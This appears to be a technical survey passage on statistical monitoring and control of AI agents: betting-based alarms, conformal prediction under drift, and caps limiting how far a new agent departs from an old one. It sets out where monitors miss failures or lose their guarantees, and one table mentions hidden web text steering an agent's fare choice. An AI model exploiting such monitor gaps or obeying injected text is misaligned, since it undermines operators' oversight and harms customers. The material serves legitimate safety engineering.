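### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

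A *false alarm* is a flag on a run that would have succeeded. Suppose a check flags 5% of such runs at each step. Over 20 steps, it flags 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of them at least once if its mistakes at different steps are independent. If the mistakes depend on each other, the share could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

Calibrated confidence doesn't solve this problem. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) give an example in *E-valuator* where it fails with only one check. A calibrated score gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. An operator who wants to stop at most 1% of the runs that would succeed stops every run whose chance is 1% or less. Out of 100,000 runs, 995 would have succeeded, and the operator stops 495 of them, a false alarm rate of about 50%. Calibration means that the score matches the share of successes among runs with that score, which doesn't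 limit the share of successful runs that the operator stops.

What the operator needs is a single bound for all steps together:

P(alarm at any step | the run would succeed) ≤ α.

Statisticians call such a guarantee *anytime-valid*, because it holds however often the operator looks and whenever the run ends.

### Betting against the run

One way to get this guarantee is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim "this run will succeed". *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) bases a general theory of statistical evidence on such games.

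The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, she chooses how much each possible observation would multiply her wealth. The multipliers can't be negative, and their expected value must be at most 1 if the run will succeed. So she can't expect to profit from a run that will succeed, whatever her strategy and whenever she quits. In a run that will fail, the observations follow a different pattern, and a well-chosen bet makes money. High wealth is therefore evidence that the run will fail.

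Let Mₜ be the wealth after step t, with M₀ = 1. The rule for the multipliers means that, in a run that will succeed,

E[Mₜ | everything up to step t − 1] ≤ Mₜ₋₁.

An *e-process* is this wealth, or any nonnegative quantity that never exceeds it. *Ville's inequality* limits how often it can become large:

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any step) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler quits as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α, and otherwise plays until the run ends. Her expected final wealth is at most 1. If she reaches 1/α with probability p, her expected final wealth is at least p/α, because wealth is never negative. So p/α ≤ 1, and therefore p ≤ α. The argument doesn't depend on the number of steps. According to *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), Jean Ville worked with binary sequences, but his result holds more generally.

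### One run by hand

Suppose a second model, the *verifier*, reads the booking run after each step and rates it "high" or "low". In the past, 20% of the ratings were low in runs that succeeded and 60% in runs that failed. For simplicity, assume that ratings at different steps are independent once we know whether the run succeeds.

A natural bet multiplies the wealth by the rating's probability in failed runs divided by its probability in successful runs. A low rating gives a multiplier of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a high one gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The bet is fair because the expected multiplier in a successful run is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

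| Step | Rating | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | High | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Low | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Low | 3 | 13.5 |

With α = 10%, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 10, which happens after step 4, just before the agent books the flight. With α = 5%, the threshold is 20, so the agent would book it.

The threshold of 1/α has to work for runs of any length, so it is stricter than necessary for short ones. If every run has five steps, a threshold of 10 flags 48% of failed runs and only 2.7% of successful ones. Lowering it to 6.75 would flag 71% of failed runs and 7.8% of successful ones, which is still within the limit of 10%. A developer can find such a threshold from past runs.

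### E-valuator

Sadhuka and colleagues' method, E-valuator, works with the scores of any verifier. Let S₁, …, Sₜ be the scores up to step t, and let p₁ and p₀ be their distributions in successful and failed runs. The wealth is the density ratio

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ).

In the example above, the density ratio is the product of the multipliers, but here the scores may depend on one another in any way. It has the fastest expected growth in log wealth of any e-process on failed runs, so it tends to detect failures early.

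Nobody knows p₀ and p₁, so E-valuator estimates their ratio. For each step, it fits a logistic regression that predicts success from the scores so far. If this gives a run the probability g of success, and a share π of past runs succeeded, the estimated ratio is

Mₜ = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

With π = 60% and g = 20%, for example, the ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

An estimated ratio is not an exact e-process, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees anything for a threshold of 1/α. E-valuator therefore sets the threshold from a separate part of the calibration data:

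1. For each of n past successful runs, record the highest value that M reached at any step.
2. Sort these maxima from smallest to largest.
3. Take as threshold the one at the smallest rank k for which P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.
4. In a new run, raise the alarm as soon as M exceeds the threshold.

M exceeds the threshold at some step exactly when its maximum over the run does, so that maximum is enough to cover the checks at every step, as the worst-step score is for prediction sets. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration runs, the false alarm rate is at most α. Averaged over that draw, the rate is at most α + δ. Both bounds hold for any score, even a badly estimated ratio, as long as past and future successful runs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

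A finite threshold exists only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With α and δ both at 5%, this requires 59 successful runs, and the threshold is the largest of the 59 maxima. Sadhuka and colleagues instead assign nine tenths of an overall limit to α and one tenth to δ. For an overall limit of 5%, that requires 116 successful runs, plus others to estimate the ratio.

The tests of E-valuator covered six datasets: GSM8K, HotpotQA, two harder sets of mathematics problems (MATH and AIME), and questions on medicine (MedQA) and academic subjects (MMLU-Pro). The three agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that reasoned step by step. The verifiers predicted success only moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70.

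E-valuator kept false alarms within the limit on all six datasets. The table shows results for HotpotQA with a limit of 40%.

| Method | False alarms | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score with a threshold from past runs | 12% | 36% |

The last two rows set the threshold the same way, and Sadhuka and colleagues attribute the difference in detection to the density ratio. But the raw score's false alarm rate was also much further below the permitted 40%. One likely reason is that this verifier outputs its probabilities as text, so many scores are tied at round numbers and the threshold can't be set finely. At equal false alarm rates, the density ratio's advantage would probably be smaller.

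Stopping runs early also saves tokens. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, so accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. This is only slightly better than skipping 14% of the problems at random, which would use about 86% of the tokens for the same accuracy. The gain was clearer on its best dataset, where E-valuator kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

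### Is the density ratio worth the trouble?

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared E-valuator with a single threshold on the raw verifier score. They set the threshold by conformal risk control or by a stricter, high-probability version of it. They monitored step-by-step solutions that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B wrote for MATH problems, using a verifier trained to judge each step.

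The single threshold with the high-probability guarantee detected about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator did, and it flagged them earlier, about halfway through the solution. Part of this lead may be an artefact, because the delay is averaged only over detected failures, so a method that also catches some failures late looks slower than one that misses them. Still, the result suggests that with a good verifier, a developer may not need to estimate density ratios. Using the threshold of 1/α with an estimated ratio is riskier. On Mistral-7B, its false alarm rate exceeded the limit when the limit was set at 5% and at 10%.

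The verifier mattered more than the method. With a limit of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions when they used the trained verifier, but only about half when they used the model's own token probabilities.

### False alarms and missed failures

A bound on false alarms limits how often successful runs are flagged, but not how many failing runs go undetected. An alarm that never goes off would satisfy it. On HotpotQA, E-valuator missed 22% of failing runs even with a false-alarm limit as high as 40%.

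The bound also doesn't determine how often an alarm is correct. Suppose an agent succeeds in 950 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor flags 5% of the successful runs and half of the failed ones. It raises about 48 false alarms and 25 correct ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are wrong. If the agent succeeded in only half its runs, 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

To limit missed failures instead, a developer can swap the roles of successful and failed runs. The gambler now bets against the claim "this run will fail", and the threshold is set from the highest wealth reached in each past failed run. The monitor clears a run when its wealth exceeds the threshold. With the same two error levels as before, at most a share α of failing runs get cleared. A booking agent could search freely but pay only once its run is cleared. However, this version doesn't limit how many successful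 runs never get cleared.

The swap also requires many failed runs, and a good agent produces few. With both levels at 5%, setting the threshold requires 59 failures. An agent that fails 10% of the time produces that many in about 590 runs, and one that fails 1% of the time in about 5,900. Developers could collect failures faster by choosing harder tasks, but those failures might not resemble the ones in normal use.

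*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on both errors at once. Its method, LeBet, learns rules that people can read, such as "the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails", and bets on how often they apply during a run. It uses the same past runs to learn the rules and set the bet. The bounds are useful only if the rules apply clearly more often in runs that need intervention than in those that don't, and if leaving out one past run barely changes what the method learns.

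LeBet was tested on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, with a small coding agent that solved 18.3% of them. LeBet saved 34.5% of the tokens and had a false alarm rate of 13.6%. Among the runs it let finish, the share of correct results rose to 21.6%. These percentages fit, for example, a test of 120 runs in which LeBet stopped 3 of 22 good runs and 29 of 98 failing ones. About 70% of failing runs would then have continued to the end, so LeBet saved a lot of computation here but did not reliably filter out wrong results.

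### MiCP: stopping early because the answer is ready

An agent can also stop early because it already has the answer. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies question-answering systems that can look up more information in each turn. Its method, MiCP, decides after each turn whether to continue and returns a prediction set when it stops.

In each turn, the model samples 15 answers, and MiCP groups those with the same meaning. It stops if the samples agree strongly enough. The prediction set then contains all the answers so far that were frequent enough to pass a calibrated threshold. If MiCP reaches the last turn, it adds the label "Can't Answer" to the set.

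The guarantee has two parts. With probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the right answer if the model would sample it in any of the permitted turns, and "Can't Answer" if it wouldn't. Stopping before the right answer has appeared is an error, because the set then contains neither. MiCP therefore gives each turn t its own limit αₜ on how often it may stop questions whose right answer hasn't appeared yet. These limits must satisfy

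Σₜ (1 − cₜ) αₜ ≤ (1 − c) α,

where cₜ is the share of questions still open at turn t that the samples can answer, and c is the share that they can answer over all turns. Suppose α = 10% and c = 70%. Wrongly stopping too early may then affect 3% of all questions. The remaining 7% is for questions where the right answer appeared but was too rare to enter the set. MiCP tries many ways of dividing the budget on separate data and picks the one with the best balance between speed and correct answers.

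Coverage in this sense is much weaker than having the right answer. A model that never sampled a right answer and always used every turn would have 100% coverage, because every set would include "Can't Answer".

Zhou and colleagues tested MiCP on five question-answering datasets with up to three turns and 300 calibration questions each. They used it with repeated document retrieval and with ReAct, a type of agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. Coverage met the target in nearly all cases. The table shows results for HotpotQA, averaged over targets from 75% to 95%.

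| Model | System | Turns (of 3) | Answers in set | Without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Retrieval | 2.56 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ReAct | 2.52 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Retrieval | 2.78 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ReAct | 2.75 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Retrieval | 2.50 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReAct | 2.59 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

On HotpotQA, MiCP saved between 7% and 17% of the turns. The largest saving was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where Qwen3.5-9B needed an average of 1.78 turns. GPT-4o-mini saved none on Natural Questions, where it always used all three. Early stopping made GPT-4o-mini's sets larger on HotpotQA, although Zhou and colleagues write in their summary that MiCP consistently reduces set size. The sets are also too large for many uses. An agent can't act on eleven candidate answers without further checks, and Qwen3.5-9B's sets averaged 43 on MuSiQue.

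### ToolChain-CRC's alarm

Opoku and Banahene add an alarm to ToolChain-CRC that can stop a run before the final answer. Let Rₛ be the risk at step s, between 0 and 1, and α the acceptable level. The alarm multiplies the wealth at each step by

exp(ηₛ(Rₛ − α) − ψₛ),

where ηₛ is the size of the bet and ψₛ is a correction that keeps the expected multiplier at or below 1 as long as the risk is acceptable. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, this happens with probability at most δ if the risk stays acceptable throughout.

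Opoku and Banahene don't give specific values for η and ψ. For example, η = 2 and ψ = η²/8 = 0.5 work whenever the expected risk at each step, given what has happened so far, is at most α. With α = 8%, a step with risk 1 multiplies the wealth by 3.8, and a step with risk 0 multiplies it by 0.52. With δ = 5%, the threshold is 20, so three steps in a row with risk 1 set off the alarm.

Unlike E-valuator's guarantee, this one covers only runs in which every step has acceptable risk. It doesn't limit how often the alarm stops runs that get into trouble and recover. If R is the audited failure label, the system usually learns it only after the run, too late for the alarm to use it. If R is a risk score that is available immediately, the alarm detects high scores, which may not mean failures. None of the experiments tests the alarm separately, so there is no evidence yet of how many failures it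 catches or how early.

### Guarantees over many runs

Two other anytime-valid methods apply to a series of cases. Each case could be a complete run, but neither method monitors the steps within it.

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) considers a developer who keeps adding calibration cases and recalculating the threshold. The ordinary guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. With 500 cases and a 10% target, the threshold's true error rate has a 48% chance of exceeding 10%. The paper's method adds a safety margin so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk stays at or below the target α at every size of the calibration set.

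The margin shrinks as data accumulate, at a rate of √(log log n / n), and Hultberg and colleagues prove that no faster rate would work. By their formula, with α and δ both at 10%, the method needs 53 cases before it returns informative sets, compared with 9 for ordinary conformal prediction. At 1,000 cases, the error rate on the calibration data must be at most 6.6%, while a guarantee for only that sample size would allow 7.6%. The method assumes that cases are independent and come from one distribution, or that there is a known formula for how the distribution has changed.

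*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) controls the share of a system's released answers that fail. In the paper's example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check against medical rules. The limit applies at all times, even while the hospital keeps training the model.

For each of 15 possible confidence thresholds, a gambler bets against the claim that releasing answers at this threshold is unsafe. When her wealth is high enough, the method certifies the threshold, and the system uses the most permissive threshold certified so far. With high probability, the failure share among released answers stays below α plus a margin at every point in the deployment. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers, provided that the safety of the thresholds doesn't drift too much. With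 α and δ both at 5%, the method needs at least 239 correct answers to certify any threshold, even with its largest bet, and the system releases nothing until then.

In 480 simulated deployments on eight sets of specialist questions, the share of released answers that failed an automatic check never exceeded the target. On the medical questions in MedQA, where the target was 20%, 31.5% of all answers failed the check. The system released 39.4% of its answers, and 11.4% of those failed. Khosravi and Huo also tested 16 deliberately difficult orderings of the questions. The failure share stayed within the target in all of them, but in 9 of the 16 the method released no answers, although their abstract describes it as "non-refusing" in every setting. The method requires an automatic check that definitively passes or fails each answer, which many agent tasks don't have.

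## When the agent's actions or the world change the data

Most of the guarantees described so far require new runs to be exchangeable with past ones. This assumption can fail in four ways for a deployed agent, and developers know more about some of them than others.

| What changes | Example | What the developer knows about the change |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The airline introduces a fare with its own baggage rule | Little, until new labelled cases arrive |
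| The agent | An updated model books without asking more often | The action probabilities of both versions, if the models provide them |
| The situations that the agent's choices lead to | Large prediction sets make the agent ask more questions, so its later decisions follow longer conversations | How the agent chooses, but not always how customers respond |
| Inputs that someone writes to mislead the agent | A travel site hides text telling agents to pick a certain fare | Nothing reliable, because the attacker can change the text |

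How far coverage falls depends on how many cases change and how badly the model handles them. If the new fare accounts for 20% of bookings and the prediction sets miss the right rule for all of those bookings, coverage falls from 90% to 72%.

### Moving a calibrated classifier to another network

Li tested an extreme change in the data by running the first stage of the attack-detection system described earlier across two datasets with the same five traffic categories. Li trained and calibrated each of six models on one dataset, then ran it with the same threshold on 2,000 cases from the other. Li tested both directions, and in all 12 combinations, no prediction set contained the right label.

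The models' top answers were right between 0.6% and 78% of the time, so coverage failed completely even where accuracy was fairly high. The models were almost certain of their answers on familiar data, which made the thresholds very strict. In one combination, a label entered the set only if Qwen-3 32B gave it a probability of at least 98.8%. On the new data, the model never gave a right label more than 86.6%.

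As a result, between 95.7% and 100% of the sets were empty. An empty set always misses the right answer, so on exchangeable data no more than about one set in ten should be empty. An operator can count empty sets without knowing the right answers, and a rate above 95% clearly means that something has changed. Li recommends monitoring set sizes and recalibrating on data from the new environment.

But empty sets don't show how accurate the model still is. Gemma-2 9B, with an accuracy of 78%, and Mistral 7B, with 4%, both produced only empty sets when they moved in the same direction. Nonempty sets can't be trusted either. When Gemma-2 9B moved in the other direction, about 4% of its sets contained a label, and all of those sets were wrong. The model had given these wrong labels a probability of almost 100%, since its threshold excluded anything lower.

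Other changes produce no empty sets. With the threshold of 0.82 from the booking example, every flight with a probability of at least 0.18 enters the set. At least one of the four flights always has a probability of 0.25 or more, so the set can never be empty. If the airline changes its baggage rule while the model still gives the old rule a probability of 99%, the set looks ordinary, but its only entry is wrong.

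### Reweighting past cases

If the mix of cases changes but the right answer to each case stays the same, a developer can correct for the change by giving some past cases more weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to do this without losing the coverage guarantee. Let w(x) be the *likelihood ratio* of an input x, meaning its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. For a new input x, past case i receives the share

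w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

of the total weight. The new case receives the remaining share, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score at which the past cases up to that score hold at least 1 − α of the weight.

Suppose 90% of an airline's bookings used to be domestic, and now only half are. A past domestic booking gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a past international one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the calibration data has 90 domestic and nine international bookings, and the new booking is international, the weights add up to 50 + 45 + 5 = 100. The new booking holds 5% of the weight, so for a target of 90%, past bookings above the threshold may hold another 5%, which is one international booking or nine domestic ones.

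The proof generalises the ranking argument for ordinary conformal prediction. If we see all n + 1 cases without knowing which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability. After the change, the probability that a given case is new is proportional to its likelihood ratio, so the method uses these ratios as weights.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, resampled so that the test cases differed from the calibration cases. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the test cases. Reweighting with the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%. Reweighting with ratios estimated by a classifier, trained to tell calibration inputs from test inputs, gave 91.0%.

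Coverage varied more from one calibration sample to the next, however, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine the threshold. A common way to express this is the *effective sample size*,

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

In the airline example, the 99 past bookings are worth about 36 equally weighted ones.

The largest ratio can greatly overstate the loss. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one small group of inputs and 0.99 for all others. In bounds based on the largest ratio, the calibration set counts as 21 times smaller. But given these ratios, the small group must have made up about one in 2,000 of the old cases, so by the formula above, the effective sample size falls by only about a sixth.

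Reweighting can't help with a new baggage rule, because the same question now has a different right answer. It also fails for inputs that could not occur under the old conditions, because the ratio would be infinite.

### Why the weights get worse over a long run

When a developer updates an agent, the likelihood ratio of a whole run can be computed exactly if both models provide their action probabilities. If the environment hasn't changed, the factors for the responses of customers and tools are the same for both versions and cancel. With π_old and π_new for the two agents' action probabilities, this leaves

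w(run) = [π_new(a₁ | h₀)/π_old(a₁ | h₀)] × … × [π_new(a_T | h_T₋₁)/π_old(a_T | h_T₋₁)].

Small differences multiply over many steps, so a ratio of 1.1 at every step grows to about 117 (1.1⁵⁰) after 50 steps. Suppose the old agent chose between two equally likely actions at each of 50 steps, and the new one slightly prefers one of them. The table shows roughly how useful 1,000 runs of the old agent are for calibrating the new one.

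| New agent's probabilities at each step | Largest possible ratio for a run | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 117 | 608 |
| 60% and 40% | 9,100 | 141 |
| 65% and 35% | 498,000 | 13 |

The new run's own weight can also be too large. The weights of 1,000 past runs add up to about 1,000, so a new run with a ratio of 117 has 117/1,117, or 10.5%, of the total weight. This exceeds the 10% error that a 90% target allows, so the threshold becomes infinite and the prediction set includes every candidate.

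In these examples, the new agent is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. The problem is harder when an agent learns from past cases and then chooses new ones, because the distribution of the new cases depends on the old ones. Prinster and colleagues credit Fannjiang and co-authors with first describing this *feedback covariate shift* in 2022, for a single round in which a model proposes new biological molecules. A 2024 paper by Prinster and others extended the weights to any data distribution, including many rounds of feedback. To weight a case, their method considers every order in which the cases could have arrived and adds up the probabilities of the orders in which that case comes last. Twenty cases have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so in practice researchers have to approximate these weights.

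### Weighting runs by similarity

Developers often can't compute likelihood ratios because tools, documents and customers have all changed at once. The full version of ToolChain-CRC therefore gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current run. Opoku and Banahene summarise each run as a list of numbers describing the request, the retrieved evidence, the tool calls and the answer. The weight of a past run shrinks exponentially with the distance between its list and the current run's.

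Similarity doesn't tell us how much more common a type of run has become, so these weights don't restore the original guarantee. The theorem instead assumes that risk changes by at most L for each unit of distance between runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the current risk is then at most

α + L × (distance between the weighted past runs and current runs).

The observed risk among the weighted past runs must also be at least √(ln(m/δ)/(2n_eff)) below α, where m is the number of thresholds tried and n_eff is the effective sample size.

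With 100 candidate thresholds, δ = 5% and an effective sample of 200 runs, this margin is 13.8 percentage points, which is more than the 8% target in the experiments. The effective sample would have to reach about 594 runs before the rule could allow even a threshold that had accepted no failures.

The constant L must also be estimated from data. Opoku and Banahene compare pairs of past runs or groups of runs, calculate how fast the failure rate changes with distance, and set L to a high percentile of the results, such as the 90th. The failure rate therefore changes faster between some observed pairs than L allows, so the resulting number is a useful indicator but not a proven limit. They acknowledge this and recommend reporting results for several values of L. They also state that no method can certify the same risk after drift without some assumption that connects old runs to new ones.

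The drift weights made little difference in the component test on synthetic data. The fixed run-level rule accepted failures in 0.4% of runs, weighting reduced this to 0.3%, and adding the margin reduced it to 0.2%, all far below the 8% target. The share of runs with an intervention rose from 87% to 90%. The live loop described earlier is better evidence that the full method helps, because the fixed rule missed its target there and the full method met it.

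### Adjusting the threshold after each case

Another approach makes no assumption about how the data change and corrects the threshold as errors appear. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule. Let αₜ be the error level used to set the threshold for case t, and let errₜ be 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. Then

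αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is the step size. With a target α of 10% and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the error level by 0.45 percentage points, which makes later sets larger. Each hit raises it by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

For any sequence of data whatsoever, the average error rate over T cases differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

The proof relies on the error level staying bounded. If the level falls below zero, the set includes every candidate, so the next case can't be a miss and the level rises again. If it exceeds one, the set is empty, so the next case must be a miss and the level falls. Adding up all the updates then shows that the fraction of misses must be close to the target rate.

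This guarantee takes effect slowly. With α₁ = 10% and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 cases, the average error rate could still be 28%, and it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 cases.

The rule also allows bursts of errors. If the error level starts at 10%, it takes 23 misses in a row before the set includes everything. The burst can be longer after a run of easy cases. If the agent gets 1,800 of them right, the error level rises to 100%, and 223 consecutive misses can follow. The error rate over the whole period would be only 11%. A larger step size shortens the bursts but makes the sets fluctuate more.

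A method can have a good long-run average without making useful predictions. If it returned every flight for nine customers out of ten and no flight for the tenth, it would meet a 90% target exactly.

Gibbs and Candès tested their rule on predictions of how much stock prices would fluctuate. They show results for four of 12 stocks, selecting those four because a fixed error level clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage over two-year windows varied around 90% only about as much as one would expect from chance.

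A stock forecaster sees the actual price every day, but a booking agent may not learn for weeks, or ever, that it chose the wrong flight. Its feedback is also selective. The agent asks the customer when its prediction set contains several flights, and so finds out which one was right. If the set contains only one flight and that flight is wrong, the agent books it and may hear nothing. An update based only on the answers the agent receives would then miss the errors it most needs to correct.

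### Adjusting decisions directly

A prediction set can be unnecessarily cautious when much of the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. A robot crossing a square, for example, doesn't need to predict the path of a pedestrian on the far side. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore adjust how aggressively an agent acts, without constructing prediction sets. Their rule has the same form,

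λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where a higher λ means more aggressive decisions, ℓₜ is the loss from the last decision, between 0 and 1, ε is the target for the average loss, and η is the step size.

Prediction sets have an obvious safe option, which is to include every candidate. Decisions may not. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is *eventually safe*: if λ stays at or below some level λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. The average loss after t steps is then at most

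ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The bound is 20% after 100 steps and 6.5% after 1,000 if ε = 5%, η = 0.1, K = 5 and the starting value is one unit above the safe level. A booking agent could make itself eventually safe by handing over to a person, but not by becoming cautious after it had paid for a ticket.

In one simulation, a robot moved among pedestrians whose paths were recorded from real people, with the target of keeping its average distance from the nearest person to at least two metres. It avoided collisions when the step size was large enough, but not when the step size was close to zero. Meeting the target doesn't rule out a collision, because a robot can hit one person and stay well away from everyone else.

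*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar bound for any stretch of consecutive steps. With a step size of one tenth of the score range, the error rate over W steps is at most α + 11/W. For a 20-step stretch and α = 10%, this allows an error rate of 65%, so such guarantees are of little use for a single short agent run.

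Switching to a cautious policy when uncertainty is high can still work well. Huang and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation where each run ended after a collision or 40 seconds. A policy trained to drive fast lasted 33.6 seconds on average at the speeds it was trained for, but only 13.3 seconds when they raised the top speed from 30 to 50 metres per second. A policy that switched to cautious driving lasted 38.7 seconds in the first test and 34.9 in the second, but it was slower, averaging 25 metres per second in the second test compared with the fast policy's 36. The guarantee covered errors in predicting the distance to other cars, and collisions still occurred.

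### Training an agent while its threshold changes

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) combines online adjustment with training. Its method, CCPO, answers questions with a cheap model and an expensive one. In each of up to four rounds, the cheap model gives an answer, and the expensive model judges it and suggests its own. A small trained policy then accepts one of the two answers or continues to the next round.

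CCPO follows every option that the policy gives a probability of at least κ and returns the resulting set of answers. During training, it updates both the policy and κ. The printed formula raises κ after a miss, which would make the sets smaller, so the intended update presumably has the opposite sign.

In theory, coverage approaches the target over time if the questions come from one distribution and the policy converges. As with MiCP, a question also counts as covered if the system could not have produced the right answer. Si and colleagues also recalibrate the finished policy on 200 separate questions, which gives it an ordinary conformal guarantee that requires no assumptions about training.

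Si and colleagues tested CCPO on HotpotQA and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The cheap models were LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, and the expensive one was GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all three. With a 90% target, coverage was between 90% and 92% on 200 test questions. Si and colleagues report cost savings of up to 30% compared with other cost-aware methods, but in their detailed results, the savings over the cheaper of two conformal baselines range from 8% to 58%. The test questions came from the same datasets as the calibration questions, so the experiments show that an agent can learn to save money under a coverage constraint, but not that the constraint holds when the world changes.

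### When a safety margin changes the behaviour it was based on

A developer can also create a shift by using a conformal bound to control the agent. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in controllers for physical systems. The usual procedure measures a model's prediction error in past runs, computes a conformal upper bound on it and gives the controller a safety margin of that size. But the new margin changes how the controller acts, and the model may be less accurate in the situations that follow.

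The counterexample is a system whose position x must not fall below zero. The model predicts that a positive control input u increases x, but it actually decreases x. The calibration runs all use a negative input, so x rises and every run is safe. The new controller computes a margin from these runs and, when x is near zero, applies a positive input to try to increase it. This pushes x below zero, and a larger margin makes the controller push harder.

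Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve the problem by updating the controller in small steps and collecting new data after each one. If an update provably raises the prediction error of a run by at most M, and the old error was below q with probability 1 − α, then the new error is below q + M with at least the same probability. Finding M requires analyzing how the system's path depends on the controller. This is possible for some physical systems, but there is no obvious equivalent for a language model, whose next action can change completely after one different word.

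KnowNo avoids this circular dependence if the person helping always answers correctly, because the robot's threshold then doesn't change the sequence of correct actions used to calibrate it.

### Conformal policy control

Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues mentioned earlier, limits how far an untested new agent may depart from an old one that is known to be safe enough. It sets this limit using data from the old agent.

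If a developer estimates the risk of several versions by reweighting the old data, then deploys the most ambitious version that looks safe, the estimate for that version will be too optimistic. Suppose 20 versions all have a true error rate of 12%, the limit is 10%, and each estimate is about as precise as a test on 200 cases. Roughly one version in five would appear to meet the limit by luck. If the estimates were independent, at least one of the 20 would almost certainly do so, and the developer would deploy a version that breaks the limit. A separate conformal guarantee for each version doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the choice of version didn't depend on the calibration data.

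Conformal policy control makes that choice part of the calibration. Let π₀ be the old agent's action probabilities and π₁ the new agent's. For a cap β, the controlled agent takes action a in situation x with a probability proportional to

min(π₁(a | x), β π₀(a | x)).

A small β gives the old agent and a large one gives the new agent.

Suppose the old booking agent asks a question first in 90% of cases and books at once in 10%, while the new one asks first in 40% and books at once in 60%. With β = 2, the value for asking first is min(0.4, 2 × 0.9) = 0.4 and the value for booking at once is min(0.6, 2 × 0.1) = 0.2. Rescaled to sum to 1, these values give a controlled agent that asks first in two thirds of cases and books at once in one third. If 2% of bookings go wrong when the agent asks first and 20% when it doesn't, the error rate is 3.8% for the old agent, 12.8% for the new one and 8% for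 the controlled one.

To set the cap, the method starts as before with a very small, safe value of β and raises it until the estimated risk reaches the limit α. For each estimate, it reweights the losses in the calibration data and includes the usual reserve for the unknown next loss. With a limit of 8% and plenty of data, the cap in the example would be just below 2.

The agent can then choose its actions by *rejection sampling*. It draws a proposed action from the new model and accepts it with probability min(1, β π₀/π₁). If it rejects the proposal, it draws again. For β = 2, it always accepts a question but accepts an immediate booking only one time in three. This produces the right proportions without adding up the probabilities of all possible actions. The agent carries out only the accepted proposal, so rejected proposals use computation but don't lead to any bookings. When β is small,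 drawing from the old model is more efficient.

The chosen cap still depends on the calibration data, so the guarantee has to account for this. Let ε be the average relative change in the cap when one calibration case is replaced by another. With exact weights and losses between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

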